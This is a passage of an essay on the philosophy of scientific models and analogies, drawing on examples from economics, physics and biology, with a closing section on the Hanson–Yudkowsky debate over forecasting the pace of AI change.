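T is a number called the temperature, which the program gradually lowers, and k is a constant that the programmer chooses. At first, the program accepts an increase equal to the starting value of kT about 37% of the time. Once T has fallen to a quarter of its starting value, the program accepts the same increase less than 2% of the time. Accepting some bad steps early keeps the search from getting stuck at the first low point it reaches. The formula comes from the physics of heat, so physicists' results about entropy and heat capacity also apply to the search. Someone who wants to know whether the program has found good settings still checks the error and doesn't need to examine any metal.

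Genetic algorithms use the vocabulary of evolution. They combine and mutate strings of numbers, and the strings that solve a problem better leave more offspring. The match is looser here because an animal's fitness depends on which other animals live around it, while most of these programs score each string by a fixed formula, regardless of the other strings.

### Models that nobody has tested

Volterra could compare a result with D'Ancona's figures, but economists often learn from models without such a comparison. In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) asks how that is possible. One of his two examples is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market.

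In the model, each owner knows how good their car is, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Any car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. Suppose the price is $1,000. Only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell. If quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, more of the better cars leave the market, and the average car on sale is worth only about $560 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades. If owners knew as little as buyers, they would trade.

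Real people do buy used cars. Akerlof described an extreme form of a tendency that he thought lowered the quality and price of cars in real markets. Sugden points out that Akerlof gave no evidence that owners of nearly new cars know much more about them than buyers do, and stated no hypothesis that data could refute. Akerlof then discussed insurance, employment and rural credit as markets that are in some way like the model.

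Sugden's other example is a game that the economist Thomas Schelling played with coins. The player scatters pennies and dimes, which stand for two groups of residents, over a board of 64 squares, leaving some empty. A resident is content if, say, at least a third of their neighbours belong to the same group, and the player moves each discontented resident to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. The board usually ends up sharply segregated, although the rule would have allowed thoroughly mixed neighbourhoods. Sugden repeated the game on a computer and got the same result.

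Both economists built a cause into an imaginary world and showed that a certain effect follows there. Concluding that the same cause produces the same effect in real cities or markets requires an inductive inference. Sugden thinks this inference deserves more confidence the more credible the imaginary world is as a description of what could have been true. In a passage quoted in the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*, he adds that the assumptions must fit both one another and what people know about causes in the real world. Like an argument by analogy, the inference starts from a similarity. Hoyningen-Huene (2018), in *Sugden on Economic Models*, notes that it relies on a "significant similarity" between the imaginary world and the real one.

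Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013) accept this conclusion in *Economic Models as Analogies*. They suggest that economists often treat a model as one more case, alongside historical episodes and experiments, and predict by judging which cases are most similar to the new problem. Their example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the players care only about money, the proposer should offer the smallest possible amount and the other should accept it. People behave differently in experiments. Those results would refute the theory if it were a general rule, but economists who treat the theory as a case can keep it alongside the experiments and ask which a particular negotiation resembles more.

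Neither argument shows that this is a reliable way to predict. Gilboa and colleagues say they are describing what economists do, not claiming it is the best method, and that their picture of the profession comes from personal experience. In *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, Sugden also accepts that many modellers see their work as exploring concepts. But the two arguments do establish that equations alone don't remove the need to judge similarity. Until someone measures what buyers and sellers know in a particular market, a reader has to decide how much that market is like the one in Akerlof's model, and two readers can disagree about that as easily as they can about how much AI is like the electric motor.

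Bailer-Jones's distinction between models and analogies holds, but as a distinction between two ways of using equations. An economist who fits an equation to centuries of economic growth and applies it to AI is reasoning by analogy until someone measures the equation's terms in AI, and with a model after that.

### Heat and spectra

Heat is a case in which physicists kept the equations and gave up the picture of a flowing fluid. Joseph Fourier's theory of conduction, which appeared in 1822, fits that picture. Once the temperatures have settled, heat passes through each square metre of a wall at the rate

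q = k(T₁ − T₂) / L

T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the wall's two faces, L is its thickness, and k is its conductivity, which depends on the material. Suppose a builder measures k for some bricks and gets 0.7 watts per metre per degree. A 20 cm thick wall of those bricks, with a 20-degree difference between its faces, loses 70 watts per square metre.

Joule's discovery that heat can turn into work refuted the theory that heat is a fluid. But a wall does no work, so the heat that enters one face still leaves by the other. The equation is therefore as accurate as it was before, and the builder can use it without knowing what heat is.

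The physicist Norman Campbell thought that an analogy was essential to Fourier's theory of heat, because nothing else would distinguish it from the many other theories that could explain the same laws. That may be true of how physicists choose a theory to work on, but it does not explain why they kept Fourier's after they stopped thinking of heat as a fluid.

In the 1840s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, applied the mathematics of heat flow to electric attraction, as Bailer-Jones and Bailer-Jones recount. Heat from a small hot ball in a large block spreads evenly in all directions. At a distance r it has spread over a sphere of area 4πr², so the flow through each square metre falls with the square of the distance. The force around a small electric charge falls in the same way, although no heat or fluid leaves the charge. Thomson could therefore reuse solutions that others had found for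 heat. Measurements of the force between charges justified this, whether or not electricity is like heat in any other respect.

The comparison of atoms with tuning forks ended worse. For years physicists searched spectra for groups of lines whose frequencies were related like the overtones of a musical note, and in 1871 Stoney seemed to have found one. Three of the four visible lines of hydrogen have frequencies in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32, as though they were overtones of a single very low note. The remaining line did not fit. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, published a formula that covers all four. In its modern form it is

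f = C(1/4 − 1/n²)

where f is the frequency, C is a constant, and n is 3, 4, 5 or 6. In units of C/144, the four frequencies are 20, 27, 30.24 and 32. Stoney's whole numbers were a coincidence.

Balmer derived his formula from measured wavelengths, without a physical picture of the atom. The formula survived, and quantum theory later explained spectra without reference to tuning forks. With heat, experimenters could measure the conductivity of an actual wall, but nobody had found anything in an atom that corresponded to the stiffness of a fork.

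### Animals as stand-ins

Model organisms are the few species, such as the mouse and the fruit fly, that many laboratories study to learn about other species. Levy and Currie argue that they are a different kind of thing from models in Godfrey-Smith and Weisberg's sense, although researchers study both in place of something they can't study directly.

Volterra decided what his imaginary sea contained, whereas the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students studied real fruit flies and had to discover how they worked. According to Levy and Currie, biologists treat such an animal as a specimen of a larger class. They rely on indirect evidence that the members of the class are alike, rather than matching the animal's features one by one with those of the target.

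Broad similarity across a class is one kind of evidence that a finding about one member applies to the others. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how sodium and potassium carry the nerve impulse in a squid. Researchers already knew that changing the amounts of these substances had similar effects on tissue from frogs, cuttlefish and crustaceans, so Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that the same mechanism might be at work there too. Common ancestry is another kind of evidence. Biologists have no live colossal squid to study, so they have used the metabolism of smaller squid in the same family to estimate how much food a colossal squid needs, assuming that relatives inherit similar bodies.

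The same species can also serve as a theoretical model. In 2012 William Ratcliff and colleagues studied how multicellular life could have begun by breeding yeast for size until its cells began to grow in clumps. They had no special interest in yeast or its relatives. Levy and Currie distinguish the two uses by how researchers justify the inference from the organism to the target.

Arguments from animals to AI cannot rely on shared ancestry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) discusses the opposite inference, in which psychologists study neural networks in place of animals or people. The networks share no evolutionary history with any living thing, so it is unclear which creatures the results apply to.

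Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli object that Levy and Currie's appeal to ancestry alone leaves out the laboratory work that helps determine what a mouse can represent, including decades of breeding, shared databases and common techniques. Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, argues that an animal represents other organisms in the same way as a scientific model represents its target. In Sartori's account, researchers need a key that translates particular facts about the animal into claims about the target, as a map's scale converts centimetres into kilometres, and they have to justify each translation separately.

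*Are Model Organisms Theoretical Models?* also separates the two practices, but for a different reason. It holds that theoretical modelling involves no inductive step, because modellers only deduce what follows from what they already know or assume about the target. This contradicts Sugden. It is a fair description of Volterra's algebra, but algebra can't settle whether it matters that the Adriatic has more than two kinds of fish.

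### The extrapolator's circle

However one classifies laboratory animals, researchers need a reason to think that a result in rats holds for people, and it is hard to see where they could get one. They study rats to learn something about people that they can't find out directly. To know that rats are a good guide, they must know that the process works the same way in people, but if they knew that, they wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

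One response is to assume a result carries over unless there is reason to think otherwise. Trott objects that this assumption makes extrapolation easiest where people know least, a weakness it shares with Bartha's test.

Steel's own solution is *comparative process tracing*, and the main example is aflatoxins, a group of poisons produced by mould. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins get cancer more often, but this could have another cause, and an experiment on people would be unethical. Ancestry can't show whether people are more like rats or mice here, because we are equally distantly related to both. So researchers compared what happens to the poison inside the body in each species.

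| | Mouse | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of metabolism | similar, but faster | similar | similar |
| Second stage makes the poison harmless | very effectively | much less effectively | much less effectively |
| Aflatoxins cause cancer | not found | yes | inferred |

A product of the poison attached to DNA in the livers of living rats and caused a specific kind of mutation. The same mutation appeared in human cells in a dish, so the rat was the better guide.

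Researchers need to compare only the stages of the process where people and the other species are likely to differ in a way that affects the result. Comparing a single late stage is sometimes enough, if any earlier difference would show up there.

The method is less reliable for comparing amounts. Human cells had more of the poison attached to their DNA than rat cells did, so the danger to people might be at least as great as the danger to rats. But the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living animals, and Trott points out that this could account for the difference.

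Economists face the same circle when they try a policy in one place and want to predict its effect in another. Khosrowi, in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that some of their formal methods require so much information about the second place that economists could use it to work out the effect there without the trial. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) concludes that Steel's method is similar in spirit to older accounts based on analogy, though more detailed. Bartha's test requires comparing the critical factors, and process tracing is a way to identify them.

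This circularity is especially hard to avoid with advanced AI, because much of the target does not exist yet. Researchers can still look for individual steps. For example, if an argument from evolution depends on a certain step, they can train a present-day system and see whether that step occurs.

### Analogies that suggest what to try

People also use analogies to find a way of working on a problem, without predicting anything about the target. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, August 2026) calls these *generative analogies*. Its example comes from the physicist George Gamow, after James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953. Gamow proposed treating the relation between DNA and proteins as a code that translates a message in four letters (the bases of DNA) into one in twenty (the amino acids that make up proteins). Four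 letters form only 16 two-letter words, which is too few for twenty amino acids, but they form 64 three-letter words, which is more than enough. The comparison was not evidence about what cells do, but it gave biologists a definite question and brought in methods from cryptography and computing.

A generative analogy succeeds if the research it leads to is fruitful. By that standard, Kelvin's attempt in the 1860s to treat atoms as vortices failed. Ratti and Zuchowski note that scientists seldom write up such failures in detail, so the known examples probably make the method look more successful than it is. Researchers may also stay with a bad analogy and collect only data that suit it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns.

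Ratti and Zuchowski's own proposal develops a comparison that the philosopher Alex London made in 2019. Doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing how they work, relying on an observed association and little theory. Machine learning systems are similar, since they find associations in data and their users can't see how they reach an answer. Researchers manage the risk in medicine with trials, which establish the dose, the kind of patient and the outcome for which a drug is useful. Ratti and Zuchowski suggest that developers compile a similar record for each system, describing the data, equipment and users it was built for, how well it performs and for whom, and what people will use its answers to decide.

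They illustrate the last item with a system that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as low-risk because few of those in the data had died. Especially intensive treatment had kept their death rate low, so the ranking was useless for deciding who should get that treatment. A record of what the data measured and what the hospital wanted to decide could have exposed the problem.

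No one has yet tested the proposal. Ratti and Zuchowski give examples of errors that such a record might have caught, but they do not compare teams that kept one with teams that did not. Also, a drug remains the same molecule after its trials, but developers may retrain a software system on new data, and its record would then describe a system that is no longer in use.

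## Is it enough for a model to share structure with its target?

A student can use water in a pipe to work out the current in a wire because equations of the same form describe both. Some philosophers of science concluded from cases like this that a model represents its target when the two have the same structure, whatever either is made of. If they were right, anyone who found equations that fit both an earlier case and AI would already have a model of AI.

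### Three kinds of match

Suppose three hills, A, B and C, are 300, 200 and 100 metres high. A map shows them as a black, a grey and a white patch, with darker shades for higher ground.

In logic, a structure is a set of objects together with the relations among them, and each relation is a list of the pairs that stand in it. For the hills, "higher than" is the list (A, B), (B, C), (A, C). For the patches, "darker than" is the list (black, grey), (grey, white), (black, white). Nothing else about the hills or the patches belongs to the structure. Frigg and Votsis (2011) point out in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism* that three people of different heights, three books with different prices and three suitcases of different weights also have this structure.

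Two structures are isomorphic if some one-to-one matching f pairs their objects so that, for all x and y,

R(x, y) if and only if R′(f(x), f(y))

Here R is "higher than" and R′ is "darker than". There are six ways to pair the three hills with the three patches, and only pairing A with black, B with grey and C with white meets the condition.

The logician Patrick Suppes held that "model" means the same in the empirical sciences as in mathematics, where a model is a structure. In 1980, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen required only that the structure of the measurements match some part of the model. A map with an extra shade that no hill needs would pass this test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016), few philosophers explicitly defended the simplest view, that representation is just isomorphism, but seeing why it fails is useful.

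A homomorphism is a looser match. Add a fourth hill, D, which is 210 metres high. The map still has three shades, one for each band of heights, so B and D are both grey and no one-to-one matching is possible. But now let R be "at least as high as" and R′ "at least as dark as". Whenever one hill is at least as high as another, its shade is at least as dark. In symbols,

if R(x, y), then R′(f(x), f(y))

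The condition applies only from hills to shades. B and D are both grey, so B's shade is at least as dark as D's, but B is not at least as high as D. Because they share a shade, the map doesn't show which is higher. Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, based a theory of representation on homomorphism. Bartels's definition was stricter than the usual one because it also included the converse condition and required every shade to stand for some hill. Bartels was willing to relax the converse so that it need hold only for some of the hills behind each pair of shades. The map meets this weaker condition for B and D, since D is at least as high as B.

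Newton da Costa, Steven French and Otávio Bueno developed partial isomorphism for cases where scientists don't yet know everything about the target. Go back to three hills, and suppose a surveyor has compared A with each of the others but has not compared B with C. "Higher than" then needs three lists:

| | Pairs of hills |
|---|---|
| The relation holds | (A, B), (A, C) |
| The relation does not hold | (B, A), (C, A), and each hill with itself |
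| Nobody has settled it | (B, C), (C, B) |

*A Model-Theoretic Account of Representation* (French 2003) defines a partial isomorphism as a one-to-one matching that pairs the target's first list with the model's first list and the target's second list with the model's second. The third lists then match as well, so the mapmaker must leave the same comparison open. When the third list is empty, a partial isomorphism is an ordinary isomorphism.

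The third list serves the same purpose as Hesse's neutral analogy. French's example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which an electron circles the nucleus according to the laws of classical physics. Those laws also require the electron to radiate energy and spiral inwards, but in the model it does not. When Bohr proposed the model, physicists did not understand how an electron could stay in such a state. French puts these states in the third list and argues that the model could represent atoms despite the contradiction.

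### Wrong maps and accidental maps

Representation runs in one direction, from the map to the hills. Isomorphism runs in both, because any matching of hills with patches on the map can be reversed. Every structure is also isomorphic to itself, but a map of three hills is not a map of itself. A homomorphism need not run both ways, but every structure is still homomorphic to itself.

Models can also misrepresent their targets. If the printer mistakenly prints both A and B in black, most people would call the result a map of the hills with an error in it. But the map is no longer isomorphic to the hills, so if representation were isomorphism, it would not be a map of them at all. Now suppose the printer gets the shades right but swaps the labels of B and C. Walkers who trust this map will climb the wrong hill. The structural account would still count it as a perfect map, because the three patches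 have exactly the same structure as the three hills if one ignores the labels and matches grey with B and white with C.

Pero and Suárez (2016), in *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, distinguish several ways for a model to be inaccurate. It may leave out something true of the target, which they call abstraction, or attribute something false to it, which they call pretence. Physicists' comparison of gas molecules with billiard balls does both. Billiard balls are hard and shiny, and molecules are neither. Drawing on Norman Campbell's discussion, Pero and Suárez also report that a box of tiny elastic balls gives the wrong result for a gas's viscosity, which in the model depends on the size and shape of the container. They show that an ordinary homomorphism from target to model requires only that truths about the target have counterparts in the model, so it allows pretence but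 rules out abstraction, which they think nearly every scientific model involves. Partial isomorphism handles omissions better. Philosophers dispute whether it can also handle deliberate distortions, such as treating the sun as a perfect sphere. French (2021), in *Identity Conditions, Idealisations and Isomorphisms*, argues that it can.

Another objection is that matches in structure are too easy to find. Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation*, argued that neither similarity nor isomorphism makes one thing represent another, even though scientists often use both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* gives the example of someone who writes down an equation at random that happens to describe how rising water temperatures affect the breeding of a fish in Colorado's mountain streams. If isomorphism were enough, the equation would represent the fish even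 if nobody noticed the match.

One object can also have many structures. In a 2010 article, also called *Scientific Representation*, Suárez uses the example of a drawing of the Forth Bridge. One can describe the bridge's steel frame as a set of beams or as a set of joints where beams meet. A square frame with one diagonal brace, for example, has five beams but only four joints, and structures with different numbers of objects cannot be isomorphic. So somebody has to decide what counts as a part before anyone can ask whether a drawing has the structure of the frame.

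### Any three things can have any structure

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more damaging objection. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can know only the structure of the physical world, not what the things in it are like in themselves. Newman replied that if we knew only the world's structure, we would know almost nothing about it.

For example, we can give a teaspoon, the moon and Thomas Reid the same structure as the hills. A relation is only a list of pairs, so we can write down the list (teaspoon, moon), (moon, Reid), (teaspoon, Reid) and call it R. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, and a relation can include or omit each pair. So 2⁹ = 512 relations exist on any three objects, and six of them put the objects in a strict order from first to last.

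So the statement "there is a relation that orders these three things as height orders the hills" is true of any three things. Someone who learns that it is true of a particular three has learned only how many there are. Votsis (2003) explains in *Is Structure Not Enough* that, according to this objection, experiments would have only the number of objects left to discover.

Naming the relation changes the result. Whether "these three hills are ordered by height as the patches are by darkness" is true depends on more than the number of hills, because the hills might be equally high. Specifying which hill goes with which patch makes the claim stricter still. Three hills of different heights can be ordered in six ways, and only one matches the labels on the map, so a surveyor with an altimeter can easily find out if the map is wrong.

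This is roughly how structuralists have answered Newman. Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, accept the formal result but deny that it affects actual scientific theories, because scientists specify what a theory is about, such as particles, genes or markets. They also object to treating a relation as a mere list. Frigg and Votsis illustrate the difference with an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. The creatures with hearts happen to be exactly the creatures with kidneys, so the two lists are identical, but having a heart is not the same as having a kidney. This difference matters for prediction because the list for "higher than" covers only three hills and doesn't help with a fourth, whereas anyone who knows that the relation is height can measure the new hill and shade it correctly.

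In *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, Lutz (2017) distinguishes two readings of Russell's claim. On the first, we know only that some relations or other have a certain structure, and Newman is right. On the second, we know the structure of the actual relations between things and lack only the identity of the things, so our knowledge is far from trivial. Either way, the defence requires giving up pure structuralism, as Bueno and Meier acknowledge, because what a theory is about is not part of its structure.

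The same caution applies to any mathematics that fits everything. The Price equation, for example, is an algebraic identity about how populations change, so fitting it to AI training would not show that training resembles evolution.

### Who decides what the map is a map of

Most structuralists have also included the people who use models in their accounts of representation. In 2008 van Fraassen wrote that nothing represents anything unless someone uses, makes or takes it to do so. Bueno and French likewise allow that representation depends partly on how scientists use a model. On this revised view, a person proposes that the map matches the hills in a certain way. The proposal explains why the map represents the hills rather than the other way round, and because the proposal can be false, the view also allows for bad maps.

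Bartels gave a different account, in which homomorphism determines which targets a model could represent correctly, and a separate mechanism, either someone's intention or a causal link, selects the actual target. Pero and Suárez object that the mechanism alone then determines what the model represents. Suppose a walker mistakenly takes the map to the next valley, which also has three hills in the same order of height. Both sets of hills match the map equally well, so no fact about structure can explain why the walker has the wrong map.

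French is less willing to give intentions such a large role. French suggests that if wind and waves happened to carve the equations of relativity into a beach, the marks might still represent something, because a theory is not the same thing as the ink or sand in which people find it. But a reader would still have to know that one symbol stands for time and another for the speed of light. Bueno and French have a better argument, that scientists' success with their models would be a miracle if the models had no structure in common with the world. This supports the view that shared structure partly explains why a good model works, but what makes it a model of one thing rather than another is a separate question.

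Even after someone has named the relation and the target, a gap remains between the model and the world. The surveyor writes the heights of the hills in a table, and anyone can check that the order in the table matches the order of shades on the map. But that check can't show whether the table is right about the hills, which depends on the altimeter and the surveyor's care.

Brading and Landry (2006), in *Scientific Structuralism*, describe this gap by distinguishing presenting from representing. A theory presents a kind of object, such as a range of three hills of different heights, through the structure its models share. To represent, it must also be about particular things in the world. They think shared structure can connect a theory to organised data but not the data to the phenomena. Van Fraassen identified the data with the phenomena, which Brading and Landry regard as an assertion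 without a justification. Realists use the miracle argument to make the connection, but Brading and Landry note that they give no detailed account of how the data come to share the structure of the world. In AI, a table of benchmark scores is organised data. A curve may fit the scores perfectly while the benchmark fails to measure the ability people care about.

### Similarity, inference and keys

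Other philosophers start from something more general than structure. Ronald Giere held that scientists use a model to represent part of the world for some purpose, and that they do this by claiming that the two are similar in certain respects and to certain degrees. Michael Weisberg made the comparison quantitative in 2013. In a simplified form, the score is

score = s / (s + m + t)

where s is the total weight of the features that model and target share, m the weight of those that only the model has, and t the weight of those that only the target has. The user chooses the weights.

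As a model of the wire, the pipe shares two features with it, the law for flow and the effect of length on resistance. The radius affects resistance differently in the two, so each has one feature that the other lacks. If every feature has a weight of 1, the shared features have 2 of the total weight of 4, and the score is 0.5. A student who compares identical wires can give the radius features a weight of 0, which raises the score to 1. A student who wants to replace two wires with one thick one might give each radius feature a weight of 4, which lowers the score to 0.2.

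This improves on Mill's ratio, because irrelevant features no longer count. But to choose the weights sensibly, the student must already know which features affect the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scoring shared features also does not easily capture features that are close but not identical, like two slightly different shades of red.

Inferential accounts define a model by what people can do with it. In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004), Suárez proposes two necessary conditions for representation. People's use of the model must direct them to the target, and the model must allow competent, informed people to draw specific conclusions about the target. If two pens on a sheet of paper stand for two ships at sea, a person can move the pens and infer that the ships might collide. If the paper stands for the ships and the pens for the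 sea, the same movements are much less informative. The conclusions need not be true, so the account also covers inaccurate models. Suárez deliberately does not specify how the inferences work.

Gabriele Contessa thought this left too much unexplained. On his account, the user interprets the model by taking each of its relevant objects and relations to stand for one in the target. Contessa also distinguishes representing a target from representing it faithfully. The London Underground logo only stands for the network, so nobody can plan a journey with it. People can plan journeys with a 1930s map of the network, but some of those plans will fail today.

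Roman Frigg and James Nguyen call their account DEKI, after its four parts: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. Their example is a machine of tanks and pipes that Bill Phillips and Walter Newlyn built to model an economy. The machine denotes a particular economy. Under an interpretation that turns litres of water into sums of money, it exemplifies economic properties, meaning that it has them and draws attention to them. A key then translates these into properties that the economy might have, and the user imputes those to the economy. On the map of the hills, the key is the legend that gives a range of heights for each shade. Sartori's account of model organisms uses the same idea. The philosophers Jared Millson and Mark Risjord object that DEKI cannot separate justified inferences from unjustified ones, and a clear legend can indeed give the wrong heights.

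All of these philosophers, including the structuralists who brought in users, agree that someone has to specify what stands for what. They disagree about what representation is, but we don't need to settle that to find out whether a result carries over from a model to its target. For that purpose, sharing structure is enough, provided that the structure consists of named relations that people have checked in both. The wire meets this condition because a student can measure its voltage and current. It is harder to judge whether a result carries over when nobody can take measurements in the target.

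### Sound that cannot escape

In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off a faint glow of heat. Its temperature is

T = ħs / (2πk)

where ħ and k are constants of nature and s is a rate that depends on the black hole's mass. For a black hole as heavy as the sun, s is about 51,000 per second, and T is about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. Space is full of radiation at 2.7 degrees, which drowns out anything so cold.

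If a fluid speeds up until it flows faster than sound, sound waves in the fast part cannot travel back upstream, just as light cannot escape from a black hole. In 1981 William Unruh showed that small sound waves in such a fluid obey an equation of the same form as waves near a black hole. Hawking's calculation therefore applies to them, and the formula for T is the same. In the simplest case, s is now the rate at which the flow speeds up with distance where it reaches the speed of sound. If the flow gains 0.3 millimetres per second over each thousandth of a millimetre, s is 300 per second and T is about 0.4 billionths of a degree. In 2019 Jeff Steinhauer and colleagues reported detecting the sound equivalent of Hawking radiation in a gas of ultracold atoms, at the temperature the theory predicts.

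Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that such experiments can confirm that black holes radiate. Their argument relies on more than the matching equations. Hawking's calculation traces the radiation back to waves so short that nobody knows which laws govern them. The equation for sound has a similar weakness, because it fails at distances comparable to the spacing between atoms. Physicists have argued that the radiation hardly depends on what happens at such short distances. Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg reasoned that if these arguments apply to both fluids and black holes, detecting the radiation in a fluid supports the arguments, and therefore also the claim that black holes radiate.

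Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich replied that this reasoning is circular. The arguments apply to black holes only if black holes obey certain conditions at very short distances, which is part of what is in doubt. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold had shown in 2005 that the radiation survives under some fairly general conditions, but they also found physically plausible cases in which it changes greatly.

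A small calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose someone thinks at first that there is a 50% chance that the fluid will radiate and a 50% chance that black holes do. This person also thinks there is a 50% chance that the two are linked, so that black holes radiate exactly when the fluid does. If they are not linked, the fluid gives no information about black holes. After the fluid radiates, the probability that black holes do is

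0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

If the person began with only a 2% chance of a link, the result is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. The experiment is the same in both cases, and it does not change the probability of the link. Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg are right that the experiment can raise the probability of the claim about black holes, but Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich are right that support for the link would have to come from elsewhere. Researchers had that support for aflatoxins because they could test human cells as well as rats, but they cannot take samples of a black hole.

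### Two curves that start together

When people can measure the target, they may still measure too little of it to tell one structure from another. Suppose weed covers one square metre of a pond and doubles every year. If nothing limits it, its area N follows the equation

dN/dt = rN

where r is 0.69 per year, the rate that produces a doubling. If the pond has room for 1,000 square metres of weed, growth may instead slow down as the space fills:

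dN/dt = rN(1 − N/1,000)

The first equation gives an exponential curve, N = 2ᵗ. The second gives a logistic curve, which rises in the same way at first and then levels off:

N = 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2⁻ᵗ)

| Year | Exponential (m²) | Logistic (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

In year 3 the curves differ by less than 1%. Someone who can measure the weed only to within 5% cannot tell them apart until about year 6. Until then, both models do equally well by Bailer-Jones's standard of how well a model makes sense of the data, but by year 10 one forecast is twice the other.

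More precise measurements of the weed would help, but measuring the pond is easier. The equations differ only in the factor (1 − N/1,000), which represents the fraction of the pond still uncovered. In year 3 this factor is 0.992, so it barely affects growth. But the pond's area is 1,000 square metres, which is less than the exponential curve predicts for year 10. Asking what makes the weed grow and what could stop it therefore lets us reject the exponential curve seven years early. The pond's size does not prove that growth will follow the logistic curve, since the weed might stop spreading sooner for lack of light or nutrients.

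### Three questions for an argument about AI

Newman's objection shows that a match in structure is worth nothing until someone names the relation. The swapped labels on the map show that naming it is not enough, because people also have to know what stands for what and be able to measure it. With the pond, a match can be good for years and still fail, so they need to know what to look for before it does. Each of these lessons gives a question to ask about an argument from an earlier case to AI:

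1. Which relation produced the result in the source?
2. What measurable quantity in AI corresponds to each thing that the relation connects?
3. What finding would break the match?

An argument has *checkable structure* if we can state which relation the model shares with its target, how to measure the counterparts in the target, and what result would break the match. The argument from the pipe to the wire meets this standard. The shared relation is that flow is proportional to the difference that drives it, and cheap meters measure the counterparts in the wire, current and voltage. The match would break if doubling the voltage did not double the current. This happens in an incandescent light bulb, where the filament's resistance rises as it gets hotter, so the argument does not cover wires that heat up enough to change their resistance.

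## Do past accelerations in growth show how fast AI could change the world?

In 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued about this question on a blog they shared. Hanson began in June with *Outside View of Singularity*, which lists four moments when growth sped up: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, of humans about 2 million years ago, of farming about 10,000 years ago and of industry about 200 years ago. He called these moments singularities and treated them as a reference class. From the earlier ones he inferred that another might already be overdue, and that after it the world economy would take between a week and a month to double. Yudkowsky expected an AI system to improve its own design and to get better at finding improvements each time, and he thought farming and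 industry were poor guides to such a process.

### Hammers and hemlock

By November, Yudkowsky was dismissing comparisons of this kind as surface analogies. Hanson answered in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008) that any way of thinking about a thing leaves out most of its details, and that the details worth keeping depend on the purpose. Someone packing a tool kit needs to know a hammer's volume and mass, while someone hanging it on a wall cares about its texture and colour. For decorating a wall, a mask with the same texture and colour is therefore like a hammer, and the likeness is superficial only if somebody uses it to pack a tool kit. Hanson thought that research on innovation and economic growth identified the right details for predicting the arrival of machine minds, and that the earlier transitions were relevantly similar in those details.

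Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, replied that using the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly settles the argument. The conclusion is built into the grouping, so we have to ask where the grouping came from. Yudkowsky compared two ways to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. We could note that Socrates is human and that other humans who drank hemlock died. Or we could reason that hemlock contains coniine, which disrupts the junctions between nerves and muscles, and that Socrates has such junctions. The second method would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. Even judging whether a hammer will fit in a tool kit takes some of this reasoning. A thin pin ten feet long has little volume or mass but is hard to fit in one, and people realise that shape matters when they imagine trying.

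Yudkowsky also distrusted extending a trend past a change in its causes. Computing power had doubled every couple of years for decades while human engineers, whose brains ran at a constant speed, designed the chips. If machines that thought a million times faster took over the design work, Yudkowsky expected progress to outpace the old trend. But engineers were already using computers to design chips in 2008, and this help had only kept the pace steady, because each generation of chips was harder to design than the last.

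Hanson was right that a similarity matters only relative to a purpose, which is also why Bartha's test ignores differences that played no part in producing the result. But as Yudkowsky pointed out, we can't apply such a test until we know what produced the result. Their views were closer than they sounded, since Hanson, in a comment under Yudkowsky's post, described the self-improvement scenario as a sudden speed-up caused by a stronger feedback loop. He added that growth economists had studied such loops for decades.

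But Yudkowsky's deeper causes had a weakness too. By Yudkowsky's own account, they supported the conclusion that things should speed up, but not that some doubling time would halve. In a 2021 debate about Yudkowsky's wider theory of intelligence, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked which successful predictions it had made in advance. Ngo complained that theories this broad can fit almost any outcome. Someone who thought AI was the next stage of capitalism could explain away counterexamples just as easily. Defenders compared the theory to thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion machines without predicting what engineers will build. The comparison is generous, since anyone can test thermodynamics by measuring an engine's heat and work, and nobody in the debate named a similar measurement for a self-improving AI.

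### Hanson's growth modes

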